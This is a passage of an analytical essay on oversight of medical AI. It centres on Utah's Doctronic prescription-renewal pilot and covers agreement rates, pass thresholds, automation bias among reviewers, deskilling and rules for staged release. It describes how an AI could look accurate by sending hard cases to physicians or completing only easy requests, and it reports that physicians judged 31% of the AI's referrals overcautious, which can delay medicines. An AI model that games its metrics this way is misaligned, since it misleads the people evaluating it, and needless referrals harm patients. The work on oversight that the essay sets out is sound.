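Supporters of scalable oversight argue that checking a specific claim is easier than judging a whole answer. In Duggan and colleagues' X-ray study, for example, radiologists often missed fractures but generally accepted them once a colleague pointed them out. If an AI critic marks a fracture, the radiologist can confirm it by looking, without having to trust the critic. Similarly, if a critic claims that a certain input makes a program fail, a programmer can check by running the program on that input.

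Sceptics reply that people can check only the points the AI raises. If the critic and the first AI share a mistake, neither will mention it, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this happens often. One commenter on Cotra's post compared the problem to that of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what they want but not how to judge the contract. The commenter thought centuries of experience had not produced a good solution.

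Both arguments seem right, but for different kinds of error. In the same X-ray study, radiologists could all see the cloudy areas but disagreed about what to call them. A critic's opinion about what to call a cloudy area gives the radiologist nothing new to check, so a radiologist who accepts it is trusting the critic.

Evaluators can measure this trust by planting false critiques. If judges reject 80% of wrong answers after a true critique and 20% of right answers after an equally confident false one, they are mostly checking the claims. If they instead reject 75% of the right answers, they are mostly following the critic, and the hospital needs to test the critic as strictly as the AI it critiques.

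## Releasing in stages and revising the threshold

Even a well-tested AI can fail on patients who differ from those in the test. In a staged release, people check every decision at first and check fewer as evidence builds up. Each reduction in checking needs its own pass threshold, because it exposes patients to mistakes that a person might have caught.

Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service from a New York startup. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. A state office that can waive certain rules for companies testing new technology agreed to let Doctronic's AI authorise renewals.

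### Three phases and no numbers

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases:

| | Patients | What physicians review | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
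| Phase Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Phase Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

The contract makes physicians' agreement with the AI (which it calls concordance) a benchmark in every phase, but never sets the rate Doctronic has to reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, requires "consistent safety" before Phase Two but also gives no figure. An auditor can't tell from these documents whether 91% agreement would pass.

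A pass threshold would also need a minimum approval rate, because an AI can raise its agreement rate by sending every slightly difficult case to a physician.

Doctronic's evidence before the launch was about treating new problems, such as a sore throat, which is not much like deciding whether a heart drug is still safe after six months. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time.

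The length of Phase One is also unclear. The contract sets it at the first 250 patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead reported a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. Deseret News (2026) reported that the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before it can leave Phase One, which would total at least 2,250 renewals. The contract allows the state office to amend the plan in writing, so the stricter count may be a later change.

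The stricter count, with 250 reviews in each class, is much safer. If all 250 are clean, the rate of serious errors in that class could be at most about 1.2%. If 250 patients were instead split evenly across nine classes, each class would have only about 28 reviews, and its rate could be as high as about 10% even if all of them were clean.

### What 91% and 97% agreement mean

Utah published the first five months of results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

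For every 1,000 cases, this works out as:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI refers the case to a physician | 87 | 193 |

The AI recommended renewing 65 (one in four) of the 258 prescriptions that the physicians would have held back. The 91% figure does not show this, because most requests are routine. These 65 renewals were not necessarily dangerous, since a physician may ask for a blood test just to be careful. In the pilot's first three months, Doctronic itself rated its disagreements with physicians as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

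Doctronic publicly cites a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as agreement if either a first or a second physician approved it. The first physician refused 9 of every 100 recommended renewals, and a second physician reversed 6 of those refusals. The reported results include no second review of the 91 approvals, so the second opinion could only raise the score. The 97% figure therefore has the same bias as the lung-scan study that re-examined only disagreements.

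If second physicians had also looked at the 91 approvals and refused even 5% of them, the results would be:

| A renewal counts as agreement if | Per 100 recommended |
|---|---|
| Either physician approved it | 97 |
| The first physician approved it | 91 |
| Both physicians approved it | 86 |

A pass threshold of 90% would give a different result depending on which row the state used.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, claims that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. For the recommended renewals, this would be true if second physicians refused about 3% of the approvals. Two physicians would then agree on 91 of every 100 renewals (88 approvals and 3 refusals), the same rate at which physicians agree with the AI. Only a second review of the approvals could show whether the refusal rate is in fact about 3%.

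### The figures to September

KUER, a Utah public radio station, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published newer data on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 (at most 26%). This is far below the 72% it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The contract's approval rate covers only "eligible" requests, which may explain some of the gap. An auditor should ask for a count of every request that dropped out, with the reason, because a system can look accurate by completing only the easiest cases.

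Physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed 600 renewals, that is a rate of 2.2%, with one-sided 95% bounds of about 1.3% and 3.4%. The pilot would fail if the state set a 1% limit on unsafe renewals and pass if it set a 5% limit. With fewer than 600 reviews, the rate would be higher. The state can now see these results, so any limit it chooses will look like a decision about whether Doctronic should pass.

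At fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, the pilot would take almost three years to reach 2,250, and longer if patients rarely ask for drugs in some classes. But the contract lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. When a threshold needs more cases than a pilot can supply, the company and the state will both be tempted to lower it. Utah could have avoided this by estimating the number of requests first and starting with two or three common classes.

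### The medical board's objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and they argued that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

This was a reasonable answer for Phase One, but the board was also worried about what would follow. The American College of Physicians argued more precisely in its own letter that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. The state had invited the board to look at agreement rates and referrals, which can't settle whether it is.

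Critics also asked who was checking the results. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, was concerned that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after the AI's release, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the five-month results came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review with ten volunteer clinicians and put Mello on an advisory group.

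On 5 October, Utah announced new pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One pilot covers first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no doctor has already chosen the drug for that patient, so good results from renewals should not count towards the acne pilot's threshold.

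Outside reviewers can still repeat the AI's mistakes if they see only the information the AI had. Suppose a recent blood test shows that a patient's kidneys can no longer handle a drug, but the patient doesn't mention the result and it isn't in the pharmacy record. The AI and both reviewers may all approve the renewal, and the case will count as perfect agreement. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on the same problem with the AI's safety rules: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

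Utah considered requiring that the AI have access to patients' full health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argued that this would hold the AI to a standard that comparable human services do not meet, and recommended encouraging access without requiring it. This argument depends on which human service the AI is compared with. An online clinic may also renew prescriptions without the full record, but a patient's own doctor usually has it. The state could measure how much the missing records matter by obtaining them for a random sample of renewals and counting how many decisions physicians would change after seeing them.

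Utah's newest proposal, a draft law the state's AI office posted on 24 November, would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft separates systems that wait for a provider's decision, systems that act first under a written protocol, and systems that treat patients without meaningful review. Doctronic's three phases roughly match these categories. The draft would stop a company from describing a monthly sample as physician review of every patient, but a physician could still look at each case and defer to the AI.

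### Reviewers who see the AI's answer

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly an AI's answer can influence the people who check it. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
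|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done alone. A renewal is also a different kind of decision. But the effect is large enough that it isn't safe to assume Utah's reviewers are unaffected.

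This influence raises the AI's agreement rate because reviewers catch fewer of its errors. Suppose 5% of recommended renewals are unsafe. If reviewers working blind catch 80% of those, they will refuse 4 in every 100 recommendations. If they see the recommendation first and catch only half, they will refuse 2.5. Agreement rises from 96% to 97.5%, and the share of patients who receive an unsafe renewal rises from 1% to 2.5%. With a pass threshold of 97%, the AI would fail under blind review but pass when reviewers see its recommendation first.

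The reviewers should therefore record their own decision before they see the AI's. In Utah, the AI also interviews the patient, so a reviewer who reads its notes depends on the questions it asked, even if its recommendation is hidden. For a random sample of requests, a clinician could interview the patient separately by phone. This would be too expensive for every $4 renewal, but it would reveal mistakes that no review of the AI's notes could find.

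Blind review also has a drawback during Phase One, when the reviewer is there to protect patients as well as to measure the AI. The AI's answer may identify a drug interaction that the reviewer missed, so the reviewer should see it after recording a decision and be able to reconsider. Evaluators would use the first decision to measure agreement, while the patient's treatment would follow the final one.

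### When the human baseline moves

Doctors' own performance can change once they start working with AI. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies performed without AI during the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

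| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to AI may become less attentive without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

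Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, objected that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so a heavier workload could explain the fall. The researchers also did not randomly assign patients to the two kinds of colonoscopy. The last row of the table partly supports the critics. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although such systems have usually raised the detection rate in trials. A busier schedule or a change in the patients would lower both later figures, while a loss of skill should mainly affect the work without AI. The study is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI made their unaided performance worse.

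Whatever its cause, the fall would affect a threshold based on a human baseline. Suppose a hospital requires that doctors using new software find adenomas at least as often as they do unaided. Software that brought doctors to a rate of 25% would fail against the earlier baseline and pass against the later one. If doctors' skills really do decline, updating the baseline every year would let each new AI be a little worse than the last.

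The hospital should keep a dated record of the original baseline, and lower the threshold only if someone accountable decides that a lower standard is acceptable. It also needs to find out why the baseline moved. For X-rays and other stored images, doctors can reread a sealed set of old cases without AI. If they do worse than the original readers, skill or attention has probably declined, and if they do equally well, the patients have probably changed. Rereading won't work for colonoscopy, because part of the skill is moving the instrument, so a hospital would have to randomly assign some patients to examinations without AI.

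A baseline can also rise. If doctors using AI now find more cancers than doctors ever did alone, a system meant to replace doctors should have to perform as well as doctors using AI.

### Rules for moving forward and stepping back

For a pilot like Utah's, the state and the company could agree on these rules before the first patient:

1. **Moving forward.** The AI enters the next phase only when the upper 95% confidence bound on unsafe renewals is below a stated limit in each drug class. A limit of 1% means about 300 clean reviews per class.
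2. **Reviewing.** Physicians who do not work for the company decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. A second physician reviews a random sample of approvals as well as the refusals.
3. **Sampling after release.** A computer picks the cases at random, and the company does not know which ones it will pick.
4. **Stepping back.** A stated number of unsafe renewals in the sample returns that drug class to the previous phase automatically.

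Utah's contract usefully allows the state to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it does not require the state to act after a particular result. An automatic rule is easier to apply than a discretionary one when officials have publicly supported a project.

The contract's 5–10% monthly sample might be too small for such a rule. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would review 50 to 100. The table shows how well different sample sizes would detect a rise in unsafe renewals from 1%, which is acceptable, to 3%. I set each trigger so that it rarely goes off when the rate is still 1%.

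| Renewals reviewed per month | Step back at | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of catching the rise in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 unsafe | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 4 unsafe | 2% | 35% |
| 300 | 7 unsafe | 3% | 80% |

At the pilot's actual pace of fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, a 5–10% sample would contain three to seven cases. A fixed minimum number of reviews would be much safer than a percentage, and would mean continuing to review every renewal until the volume grows.

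A new version of the AI should also return to an earlier release stage, at least until it has passed the original tests and a short period of full review. TechTarget reports Mello's warning that vendors may change a tool significantly after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny. The same rule should apply when the company adds a drug or the AI starts serving a different group of patients.

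Sampling measures whether physicians approve of the AI's decisions, but finding out whether patients do well requires measuring outcomes. Utah had no robust evidence of benefits after three months because it had left most outcome measures for later phases. Its pilot may also be too small to provide that evidence. If 1% of patients normally suffer serious harm from their medicines within some period, the state would need about 2,300 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 2%. It could pool data with other states to reach that number, or reduce the number needed by counting more common events, such as patients running out of a medicine.

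Patient outcomes can justify either loosening or tightening the threshold. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious, and the state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system. But a patient who waits for a physician may miss doses of a blood thinner. If follow-up shows that these delays cause more harm than the unsafe renewals they prevent, the state should allow the AI to refer fewer cases. If it shows that reviewers had been approving renewals that later put patients in hospital, the state must lower the limit on unsafe renewals or give reviewers better information. In both cases, the state should publish the new threshold and the reason for it, then test the AI on patients whose results were not used to set the threshold.
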